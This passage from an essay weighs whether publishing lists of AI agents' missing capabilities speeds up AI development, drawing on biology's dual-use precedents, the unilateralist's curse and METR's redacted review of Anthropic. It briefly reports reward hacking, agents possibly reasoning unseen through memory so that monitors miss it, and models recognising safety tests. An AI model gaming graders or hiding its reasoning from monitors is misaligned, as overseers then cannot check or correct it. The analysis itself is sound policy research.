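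The value of r also cannot be high for every kind of progress. If every part of AI development moved forward by a day, AI would arrive a day sooner and nobody would get any time back, so r averages zero across all kinds of progress. It is higher for neglected areas, where companies could easily expand later, and lower for areas that already receive heavy investment. Christiano thought r was probably above zero for software and well below zero for better or more plentiful computing hardware.

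By this reasoning, the argument is weaker for agents in late 2026 than it was in 2023. Agents are now among AI companies' main products, so fewer easy improvements are probably left. Some of the valuable later days may also have arrived, which would bring w closer to one. If r has fallen to 0.2 and w to 1.5, for example, each day of acceleration causes a net loss of 0.7 of a day. The argument remains stronger for neglected gaps with easy fixes, which are also the gaps that a list is most likely to help close sooner.

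Christiano also took into account that AI will do much of the later research itself. Suppose it makes research five times as fast. Work that would have given back half a day now gives back only a tenth of a day, but safety researchers can do five times as much in that time. For them, r × w is 0.1 × 10, which is still 1, so he concluded that the two effects cancel. But they cancel only for work that AI speeds up. A parliament that takes six months to pass a law gets back the same tenth of a day but works no faster, so the net effect is 0.1 × 2 − 1, a loss of 0.8 of a day.

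### Agents built from readable steps

Christiano also thought that better agents could make AI safer directly. The agents he had in mind in 2023 split a job into smaller tasks that a person could understand, passed the results along in ordinary language, and at every step chose an action that people would approve of. Better agents of this kind would also let developers reach a given level of ability with weaker models, which he thought were less likely to deceive them. He added that such agents seemed able to reach human-level usefulness before any serious reward hacking, in which an AI scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

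Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that this described few real systems. Auto-GPT, a well-known program that broke tasks into steps in this way, did not work, and he expected companies to use end-to-end reinforcement learning instead. In that method, developers reward an agent for the final result and let it work out how to achieve it. Habryka expected such agents to do more of their planning internally, and he considered end-to-end training one of the worst ways to build AI that people could check or align.

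Christiano replied that models did much better when they could reason in words, and offered to bet that the advantage would grow. He expected end-to-end training to add little. Both he and Habryka have turned out to be partly right. Reasoning in words became central to the best models, and OpenAI's models did far better on ARC-AGI-3 when they could keep their earlier reasoning. But companies trained these reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning, as Habryka had expected. Reward hacking has also become a common problem, long before agents can match people at most jobs. Mowshowitz, for example, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to do what an automatic grader would reward.

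People can therefore still read much of what agents write as they work, but they can't assume that every step is there because a person would approve of it. Continual learning could reduce how much they can see. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that an agent might one day read and write its memory without producing any text, which would let it reason at any length without anyone seeing it. Monitoring its written reasoning might then no longer be enough.

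Habryka's objection doesn't defeat the case for sharing information, and he himself thought sharing was probably still good overall. The overhang argument works the same way whether or not people can read an agent's steps. But if they can't, better agents don't bring the direct safety benefit that Christiano hoped would offset some of the harm.

### Where "five to ten times" comes from

Christiano's estimate that sharing does five to ten times as much good as harm depends on several guesses. He expected better precautions and policies to bring large benefits, and the overhang and insiders' existing knowledge to limit the harm. He also argued that enthusiasts were already pushing AI forward so hard that they were running short of computing power, money and trained scientists. He therefore thought that each increase in enthusiasm would speed up AI less than the last, while clearer evidence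 could still change policy a great deal.

A benefit five to ten times the harm leaves room for error. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10% and sharing evaluations cuts it by a fifth, or two percentage points. The acceleration then adds back 0.2 to 0.4 points. If the harm has doubled since 2023, because the overhang has shrunk and developers have more use for information about weaknesses, it is now 0.4 to 0.8 points. The benefit of sharing is still 2.5 to 5 times the harm.

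A list of missing capabilities could have a very different ratio of benefit to harm, because Christiano was estimating the effect of sharing much more, including what models can already do. Suppose a list provides a tenth of the benefit, or 0.2 points. If it also causes a tenth of the doubled harm, the ratio is still between 2.5 and 5. If it causes half of that harm, because developers find the gaps more useful than anything else in an evaluation, the ratio is between 0.5 and 1, and publishing is at best neutral.

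An author might improve the ratio by leaving out entries such as long-horizon planning. But a forecaster who took the shorter list as complete would expect general agents too soon, just as if the author had overlooked a gap. The author could prevent this by stating that the list is incomplete, but readers may then try to guess what is missing.

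## What biology's rules for dual-use research suggest

Biologists have argued for more than twenty years about what to leave out of their publications. Much of their work is dual-use research, meaning the results could be used for both great benefit and serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus escapes a vaccine helps vaccine designers, but could also help someone trying to defeat the vaccine. Governments, universities and journals have handled such studies in several ways, and some of their decisions are now old enough to judge.

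### Naming dangerous experiments in public

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) shaped much of the American debate. Biologists call it the Fink report, after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink. The committee named seven kinds of "experiments of concern", such as making an infectious agent more lethal or a vaccine ineffective. It wanted researchers to get approval for these from the safety committees that already oversaw genetic engineering at about 400 American institutions.

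The National Research Council committee preferred building channels through which scientists and government agencies could alert each other to problems over banning whole areas of research. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the committee's report left publication to scientists' judgement and recommended a new advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The committee also thought that rules for American researchers alone would achieve little, because people all over the world already had the knowledge and tools.

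The seven experiments are a public list of dangerous abilities. A terrorist could read it as a list of things to try, but would learn very little from a phrase like "make a vaccine useless", and scientists can't take special care over certain experiments unless someone tells them which ones. American policies since then have included similar lists. Biologists routinely publish the names of dangerous abilities but argue about whether to publish the methods for achieving them.

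### The bird flu papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals in the laboratory. H5N1 doesn't spread easily from person to person, but it is often fatal. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites World Health Organization figures of 454 deaths among 860 confirmed human cases since 2003. Another virologist, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

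Akst recalls in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that in December the NSABB asked for certain details to be removed before publication. Butler and Ledford (2012) report in *US biosecurity board revises stance on mutant-flu studies* that, besides worrying about terrorists, the board feared the details would prompt more laboratories to work on the viruses, which would make an accidental release more likely. This fear is very close to Sotala's worry about lists, because these laboratories would have meant no harm.

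Redaction would have made the experiments harder to copy, but that was only part of what the board wanted. The most interesting news, that someone had succeeded, was already public, and a laboratory looking for an exciting new topic could recognize one from that news alone.

The board changed its mind in March 2012, after seeing revised versions of both papers. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 on Fouchier's. One of the board's reasons, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, was that countries must share information freely to prepare for a pandemic together. Kawaoka gave another reason in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. He thought the board had realized how few changes separated circulating viruses from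 ones that could spread through the air between ferrets. People monitoring wild birds would want to know which changes to look for. The World Health Organization had already advised full publication, and the US government agreed in April.

The board reversed its position because it decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, so the reversal doesn't show that it was wrong to fear a rush of new laboratories. No one can now measure how many laboratories the papers alone would have attracted, because a moratorium temporarily halted this kind of research and funders then introduced new checks.

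### From review to prohibition

The US government announced its first policy on dual-use research in the same week as the board's reversal. It added rules for universities and other institutions in 2014 and for possible pandemic pathogens in 2017. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined all three. It required institutions and funders to review nine kinds of experiment on listed germs and toxins. Work that could produce a more dangerous pandemic pathogen also needed a review by a panel from the funder's parent department. Scientists had to plan how to do the experiments safely and how to communicate the results safely.

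The 2024 policy set a high threshold for dangerous knowledge. It covered research when experts could reasonably expect it to produce knowledge that someone could misuse "with no, or only minor, modification" to pose a significant threat. A list of missing AI capabilities would fall far below that threshold. Turning the statement "agents don't get better at a job by doing it" into a general agent would take much more than minor modification. Working code for a new learning method might come much closer to the threshold.

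The government rescinded the policy soon after introducing it (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025), so it hardly had a chance to work. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but that month President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous experiments and called for a replacement policy.

The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, came out on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously damage society, for example by making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, or by bringing back an extinct one. If a project only might have such a result, an independent board must first confirm that it won't. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under the rules, and the board can audit up to a quarter of the proposals declared to fall outside them.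 An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The policy names information hazards among the serious consequences that count against an experiment, but its provisions on publication are much weaker. Journals "could consider" reviewing some manuscripts more strictly, and ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary, says the government doesn't intend to impede publishing. The government therefore mainly tries to prevent dangerous results from being produced, because they are hard to contain afterward.

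The 2024 policy relied partly on a list of germs, while the new one covers any germ if the risk is high enough. This makes it harder to evade but also harder to interpret. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the reaction, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a long-standing supporter of tighter rules, who thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, one of Lewis's co-authors, believes the government wants to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that agencies suspended in 2025 were still suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A rule against publishing "hazardous" AI gaps would be at least as vague, since nobody has agreed on which gaps are hazardous.

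The US government's 2026 policy also lets scientists use computers to design new germs, which is the part of biology that most resembles AI research, unless the work involves certain foreign countries or institutions. The rules apply as soon as scientists propose to make such a germ. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI's use in biology but have not called for a ban.

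### How much one fact helps an attacker

These policies mostly sort experiments by what they might produce. Lewis and colleagues instead consider who might read the result and what those readers already know. They suggest asking how much a fact adds to what is already widely available. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle, in which the hardest piece to find is the most dangerous to publish but matters less if many other pieces are still missing.

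Suppose an attacker needs three pieces of information, and has a 90% chance of finding each of the first two and a 10% chance of finding the third. The chance of finding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. Publishing one of the easy pieces raises this to 9%, while publishing the hard one raises it to 81%. If two of the pieces were hard to find, publishing one of them would raise the chance only from about 1% to 9%.

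A list of missing AI capabilities does much less than this, because it names the pieces without supplying them. But the same reasoning implies that an entry becomes more hazardous as other gaps close, since the gap it names is then more likely to be the bottleneck. Falling costs can also make an entry more hazardous. If only three companies can afford to work on a gap today, hundreds may be able to in five years, when the list will still be online.

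Lewis and colleagues also distinguish between a few skilled attackers and many unskilled ones. Suppose three hostile governments each have a 95% chance of thinking of an idea without help. Publishing it increases the number of governments that know it by 0.15 on average. If 1,000 amateurs also each have a 1% chance, publishing it informs another 990 people on average. So an easily discovered idea can be safe to publish if only governments could use it, but dangerous if amateurs could too.

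They advise publishing in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers, and making that decision before doing the research, when there is nothing yet to leak. They think researchers should usually be cautious when uncertain, because underestimating a danger tends to be worse than overestimating it. They also warn that arguing publicly over whether to release something draws attention to it and shows attackers which ideas experts fear most.

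Their case studies show that caution can also go wrong. In 2013 scientists reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because there was no known treatment. Without the sequence, however, few other groups could work on one. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had delayed this finding, and the danger it protected people from was much smaller than the scientists had thought.

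Publication went better in 2001, after Australian researchers accidentally made a mouse virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Some experts feared that terrorists would try the same change on smallpox. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, partly because other well-meaning scientists might otherwise make the same mistake with a more dangerous virus. Others later credited the paper with prompting work on smallpox drugs, since it showed that vaccines might not be enough. But another Australian group thought the result was predictable. If so, the paper gave attackers and defenders less new information than the argument over it suggested.

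### What al-Qaeda learned from American warnings

Some of the strongest evidence that a warning can create the interest it is meant to prevent is an April 1999 message about chemical and biological weapons. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote it to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif, and a journalist later found it on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri's statement that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He explained that the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing concern that such weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

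He may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the population.

Lewis and colleagues cite the case as one in which American concern prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme, but the history is less clear. George Tenet, the former CIA director, thought al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Al-Qaeda had also set up a committee on weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s, and bin Laden declared in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. Harmouch (2026) likewise describes a longstanding ambition. The American warnings probably turned a general wish for weapons of mass destruction into a specific interest in biological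 weapons. If so, they would be a clear example of an attention hazard.

The warnings directed al-Qaeda's effort to a new goal, but that effort produced little, so the third step from publication to harm failed. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist couldn't obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor was still at work when the American-led invasion of Afghanistan in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory.

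An AI company is much less likely to fail at that step, because it already has trained staff and plenty of computing power. That makes a list more dangerous than the memo suggests. But a list is less dangerous in another way, because AI developers already see their own agents fail every day, while al-Qaeda's leaders may have known very little about biological weapons before they read about them.

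The memo also shows that a claim about difficulty can matter as much as the name. Zawahiri was impressed by claims that the weapons were easy to make, but his own group found them hard to make. Similarly, developers have a stronger reason to act if an author says that routine engineering would give agents a missing ability than if the author says only that agents lack it.

### The warning about mirror life

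In December 2024, 38 scientists publicly warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody could yet build. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and natural organisms mostly use one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that people's immune systems might fail to recognise it, and that it could also endanger animals and plants. They thought someone might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

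The warning began in private. According to Zimmer (2024), the biologist Kevin Esvelt took his concerns to the funder Open Philanthropy, which brought together scientists working on mirror cells and experts in immunity, plants and evolution. *Mirror Life*, a Think Global Health article by two of the warning's authors, says that some members of the group had spent years working toward the technology they now warned against.

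They then published an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report on how someone might create mirror bacteria and what could go wrong. According to the report, building a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and specialised supplies. A reckless or malicious group could hardly do this alone, so it would need help from funders and scientists who did not realise what they were contributing to. They went public because they thought a warning would make such help much less likely while giving a malicious group very little it could act on.

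They asked funders to promise not to support the work and scientists to pause it (AAI, 2025). Many scientists took the warning seriously. The biologist John Glass says "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life would be a terrible idea (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). Several authors helped found a charity to study the risk. In July 2026 the US government included mirror organisms in its funding ban, in a footnote. But *虎嗅网* reported in September that no government had passed a law against the research and that some scientists thought a ban was premature. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes scientists who doubt that anyone could make such an organism soon.

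*A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirms that mirror life still did not exist in November 2026. This is weak evidence that the warning worked, since those who issued it had not expected anyone to succeed before the mid-2030s. No one is known to have taken up the work because of the warning, but a secret programme would be hard to detect.

The warning about mirror cells is the most encouraging precedent for publishing the capabilities AI agents still lack, because it described both a danger and the obstacles to it, and governments and funders acted years in advance. But it worked by persuading the scientists closest to making a mirror cell, who could stop and do other interesting research. A company that stopped trying to make its agents more general would be giving up its main source of future income. Telling it which obstacles remain wouldn't make it more willing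 to stop, unless it also became convinced that success would be a disaster.

### Fixing a weakness before describing it

Companies that make DNA to order check for dangerous requests, usually by comparing each order with known harmful sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested these checks by using AI to redesign harmful proteins, much as a student might reword an essay to escape a plagiarism detector, and thousands of the redesigned versions got through.

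The researchers worked with people across the industry to develop better software, which screening providers adopted. The team then published the findings in *Science* but placed the sensitive data under managed access, so only vetted people could obtain it, under set conditions. Readers learned that a weakness had existed, how serious it was and that there was now a partial remedy, without receiving the redesigned sequences.

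This approach applies to few entries on a list of missing capabilities. Wittmann and colleagues had found a gap in a defence, and closing it made people safer. If agents can't plan for a month without help, that limits the harm they can do, so fixing it before publication would create the danger the author fears. The approach suits weaknesses in AI's safeguards much better. For example, an evaluator who discovered that AI models could recognise a common safety test could help companies replace the test before describing the problem in public.

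### Where the comparison breaks down

The people whom biologists worry about differ from the readers of an AI list in several ways:

| | Dangerous biology | Missing AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Feared reader | A rare attacker | A well-funded developer |
| What that reader lacks | Knowledge, skill and materials | Time, or a good choice of priorities |
| Readers needed to do harm | Possibly one | Enough to change a large project |
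| Who needs the information for protection | Scientists and health agencies | Safety researchers, governments and the public |
| Who can enforce a rule | Funders and research institutions | Mostly the companies themselves |

A biologist has to think about the worst possible reader, because a single reader out of 10,000 could use a paper to start an epidemic. A researcher who lists AI's missing capabilities should think instead about the list's total effect on developers' work, since one engineer who reads it and spends a month on memory will hardly affect when general agents arrive. Biology's rule that uncertainty calls for caution is therefore weaker for most lists, because a researcher who underestimates the hazard will probably speed up development slightly rather than cause a catastrophe that would otherwise never have happened. The case for caution is much stronger when a list includes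 a neglected gap that might be the last one.

Lewis and colleagues' reasoning about skilled readers is another reason to think that familiar gaps are safe to name, since the leading AI companies are few and capable. Small groups are more like the 1,000 amateurs, since a list may give them ideas they wouldn't have had. But an amateur biologist might use a weapon himself, while a small AI group usually does harm only if a large company adopts its method. Companies can often do this easily, since academics publish their methods.

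The advice to help defenders more than attackers is the hardest to apply to AI. In biology, a laboratory can send data to health agencies without sending it to terrorists. But AI safety researchers and developers often work for the same company, and sometimes the same person does both jobs. If an outsider privately tells a company's safety team that continual learning will soon undermine its tests, the company's developers may hear about it the same day.

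A list also can't inform voters or correct people's predictions if only approved experts may see it. Managed access makes more sense for detailed tests, because a legislator can learn that agents fail at a kind of job without seeing the test questions. Readers of *Science* could learn about the weakness in DNA screening in much the same way, without seeing the sequences.

Several of biology's other practices also suit AI research. An author can ask what a list adds to what developers already know, decide before creating the tests how much detail to publish, and get an opinion from someone with no stake in the result. Authors can also name a dangerous goal without giving instructions for reaching it, as the Fink committee did with its seven experiments. This protects people less in AI, because a developer with excellent engineers may need only the goal, while a terrorist who knows what he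 wants may still have no idea how to do it.

Enforcement is the part of biology's rules that transfers least well to AI. The US government can control much of academic biology because it pays for it, and universities work hard to avoid losing five years of grants. Even in biology, this control has large gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety and security, and that federal policy generally doesn't cover privately funded research, except under a programme for certain dangerous agents. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal money to follow similar rules. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same limitation in the new rules on ordering DNA.

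Private money pays for most of the leading AI research, so copying biology's system would not cover the companies most able to build the missing capabilities. It would mainly restrain academics with government grants who publish lists of those capabilities. A funder could ask a professor to remove a test from a paper, but it couldn't stop a blogger from publishing the same test.

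## Who should decide, and what lies between a full list and silence

When several people have noticed the same gap and any of them can publish it, whoever is most confident that publishing is harmless determines the outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this leads to too much publishing even when everyone means well.

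### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose ten researchers each know about an unpublished gap, and publishing it would do one unit of net harm. None of them knows this figure, so each makes her own estimate of the effect, with an error that has a standard deviation of one unit, and publishes if she thinks the effect would be good. Each has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that all ten stay silent is 0.841¹⁰, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 82%.

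Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The person who acts is one of those in the group whose errors pointed most strongly towards acting. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, the winner's curse. The winner has offered more than anyone else thought the item was worth, and may well have paid too much. Another common example of the unilateralist's curse is the introduction of rabbits to Australia, where a few people's decision affected a continent.

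The curse does the most damage when the harm is about as large as people's errors in estimating it. If naming the gap did three units of harm, the chance that any of the ten would publish would be only about 1%, and the expected loss would be 0.04 units. If it did a tenth of a unit, somebody would almost certainly publish, but the expected loss would still be only 0.1 units, compared with 0.82 in the original example. The curse is therefore a bigger problem for neglected gaps, whose effects are hard to judge, than for gaps that every company is already working on.

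The risk also grows with the number of people who could publish, from 29% with two people to nearly 100% with fifty. A researcher who finds that many colleagues know about a gap and have kept quiet should ask whether they had a reason. Often the colleagues will just have thought the gap too obvious to mention.

### Voting, averaging and vetoes

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people in this position from acting on their own judgement alone. The group can discuss the evidence and decide together. Each member can allow for the curse when deciding, as a careful bidder lowers her bid. Members can also defer to a procedure such as a vote, even if they disagree with the result.

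The table compares several rules for the same ten people. In the last column, publishing would do one unit of good instead of one unit of harm.

| Who decides | Chance of publishing a harmful list | Chance of publishing a useful list |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with nobody else able to publish | 16% | 84% |
| Any of the ten | 82% | Almost 100% |
| Any of the ten, but only if she estimates a benefit above 1.1 units | 16% | 99.8% |
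| A majority of at least six | 0.2% | 99% |
| The average of all ten estimates | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 18% |

The last row shows the opposite problem. If everyone has a veto, the most pessimistic person decides, and there is an 82% chance that the group blocks a useful list. An organisation can easily create this rule by accident, for example by requiring the lawyers, the security team and the chief executive to each approve a paper.

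The rule in the third row is the most practical for someone working alone, because she can follow it without telling anyone about the gap. She only has to demand a clear benefit before she publishes. But she has to guess how many other people could publish, and the rule works this well only if they follow it too.

Voting and averaging work well in the table because the ten people make independent errors. In practice, they may have read the same essays and talked to the same friends. If half the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, a group that averages its estimates publishes the harmful list 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. Asking ten more people from the same circle would barely lower that rate, so an author would do better to ask a few people who disagree about AI.

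Someone in Sotala's position faces a further difficulty. If she asks her colleagues whether she should explain why general agents are further away than they believe, their estimates of the harm will depend on the belief she wants to dispute. A colleague who thinks only one gap remains will consider it very dangerous to name, while she may think five others remain as well.

Conformity also has a doubtful record. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, and argues that acting without general consent usually does good. People tend to celebrate the rebels who turned out to be right, which makes acting without consent look better than it was. Still, the record is a good reason to treat a majority's opinion as evidence rather than as binding.

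### A funder that asked first

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then a senior program officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, used a survey to check whether she was about to succumb to the curse. She wanted to fund better measurements of what AI agents could do in the real world. She expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits would outweigh that, because people would have more warning and could tie precautions to capabilities.

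Before inviting applications, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. She tried to include academics, policy specialists, AI company staff and pessimists such as Soares, who doubted that measurement would lead to useful action. She sent them a page on the risks and benefits, and a longer description of the projects she might fund.

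Of the 47 people asked, 30 replied. Twenty-five thought the project positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative, none chose plain "negative", and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been against it, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. But if everyone had a veto, the one person who leaned negative could have stopped the project.

The respondents were less comfortable than these totals suggest. Eleven of the thirty said their first instinct was to feel torn. Habryka leaned positive, but said his answer depended on how much research into more capable agents the money would fund. He thought funding a $5 million training run on a large variety of games would be bad, but funding experiments that cost less than about $1 million would probably be good.

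One critic argued that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, chose the respondents herself, and opened her message by saying she wanted to launch the project. The survey wasn't anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant from Open Philanthropy had a reason to agree with her. Cotra did ask respondents to suggest people or schools of thought she had missed, and nobody did. She also disclosed that she was married to Paul Christiano, who ran the parent organisation of ARC Evals, and said that ARC Evals could not apply.

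Social pressure could have led some doubters to lean positive, but it would have had to sway at least ten of the 25 to account for the majority among those who replied. An anonymous survey run by someone else would have been an easy way to address this objection. It would not have ruled out errors that the respondents shared, since everyone Cotra asked worked on the same problem and read the same page of arguments.

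The survey is good evidence that Cotra wasn't an outlier among safety researchers in 2023. It is weaker evidence about lists of missing capabilities, because she asked about funding for measurements in general, which would also show what agents could already do.

### Five ways to disclose less

Authors don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The main alternatives protect different things:

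| Form of disclosure | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Stating only that gaps exist | Developers learn almost nothing | Nobody can check the claim or plan for particular gaps |
| Scores without a diagnosis | Forecasters can follow progress | Readers don't learn why agents fail |
| Private sharing with trusted researchers | Colleagues can criticise the details | The public and other scientists can't |
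| Delay | Everyone sees the details eventually | The information may be out of date |
| Outside review with redactions | Readers get an informed judgement | They can't fully check it |

A researcher who says only that gaps exist can still prove later which gaps she had in mind. She can put her list in a file, calculate a short string of characters from it (a cryptographic hash) and publish the string. Nobody can recover the list from a properly made hash, but when she releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that she hasn't changed it. Until then, the hash wouldn't persuade anyone, and a dishonest author could publish hashes of a dozen different lists and later reveal only the best one.

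Readers can debate scores as soon as they are published. A legislator could learn from OpenAI's published success rates for tasks of different lengths how much agents still depended on people, without learning why the agents failed. A developer learns more from separate scores for each ability. A researcher worried about how much developers learn could publish only the total, but a forecaster could not then tell whether agents had ten small weaknesses or one serious one.

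Private sharing can bring back the unilateralist's curse, since everyone who receives a list can publish it. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, and they act independently, the chance of a leak that year is 18% with ten recipients and 64% with fifty. A small group is safer, but its members are more likely to share blind spots. Authors can reduce the risk by naming the gaps to a wide group and giving the tests to only a few people, much as biologists use managed access for sensitive data.

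Delaying publication works best when something will make the information less dangerous in the meantime, such as a company fixing a weakness in its safeguards. Otherwise, the author has only postponed the decision. Readers also lose more from a delay when AI is advancing quickly. If models improve twice as fast as before, a list published six months late is as out of date as one published a year late used to be.

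### What METR could print about Anthropic

Anthropic has tried outside review more thoroughly than anyone else. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it might help malicious people and some, such as information about computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore wanted evaluators with deep access to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

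METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows what this arrangement can achieve. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

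METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended heavily on that material, as they did in this case. The table shows what remained after the redactions.

| Question | What METR could tell the public | What readers could not check |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks | Important intermediate measures and estimates of progress in algorithms |
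| How much of the speed-up comes from AI? | Most of it, perhaps 80% | Important reasons for this judgement |
| What could slow it down? | METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | The details of possible bottlenecks |
| What will happen next? | The speed-up could increase | Details of forecasts for future models |

The published evidence for the doubling came mainly from an index that combines benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was close to 1.3 or 3. A reader with only the benchmarks could therefore believe that progress had hardly sped up, and would have to trust METR that the redacted evidence pointed to a larger change.

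The redacted analysis of bottlenecks is the part closest to a list of missing capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating, and he regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis behind this finding. If METR had considered five possible bottlenecks and overlooked a sixth, an outside expert might have noticed the omission, but only if she could see the other five.

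Readers could still use the headline figure, as Cotra (2026) did in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She now works at METR, but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted material. She reasoned that if better software had doubled the overall pace, software progress must be two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power had not sped up. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and that computing power matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times. After allowing for the easiest ideas running out, she estimated about ten times.

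This calculation depends on AI being the main cause of the speed-up, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this. If AI had sped up software progress by a factor of only 1.5 and other changes accounted for the rest, her formula would give 1.5², or 2.25 times, before the allowance for harder ideas. Outsiders can reason from a published number, but they can't tell how far to rely on it when the reasons behind it are redacted.

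METR's access was most valuable where Anthropic's private and public accounts differed. Brinsa (2026) describes one case in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

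The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety rules have a threshold at about that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers could not have worked this out from the public version alone.

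METR disclosed limits to its independence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

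Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's report on GPT-5 left out details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background to an interim report, but Lucas Sato of METR said these redactions had no effect on its conclusions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the evaluators its own report both with and without redactions, so they could compare the public version with the full one. A statement that "some material has been removed" is therefore nearly useless unless someone who has read the material says how much it matters.

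### Withholding attacks on encryption

Anthropic and OpenAI had a different reason for secrecy a month later. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, did not immediately threaten the public, and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards approved by the US government. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

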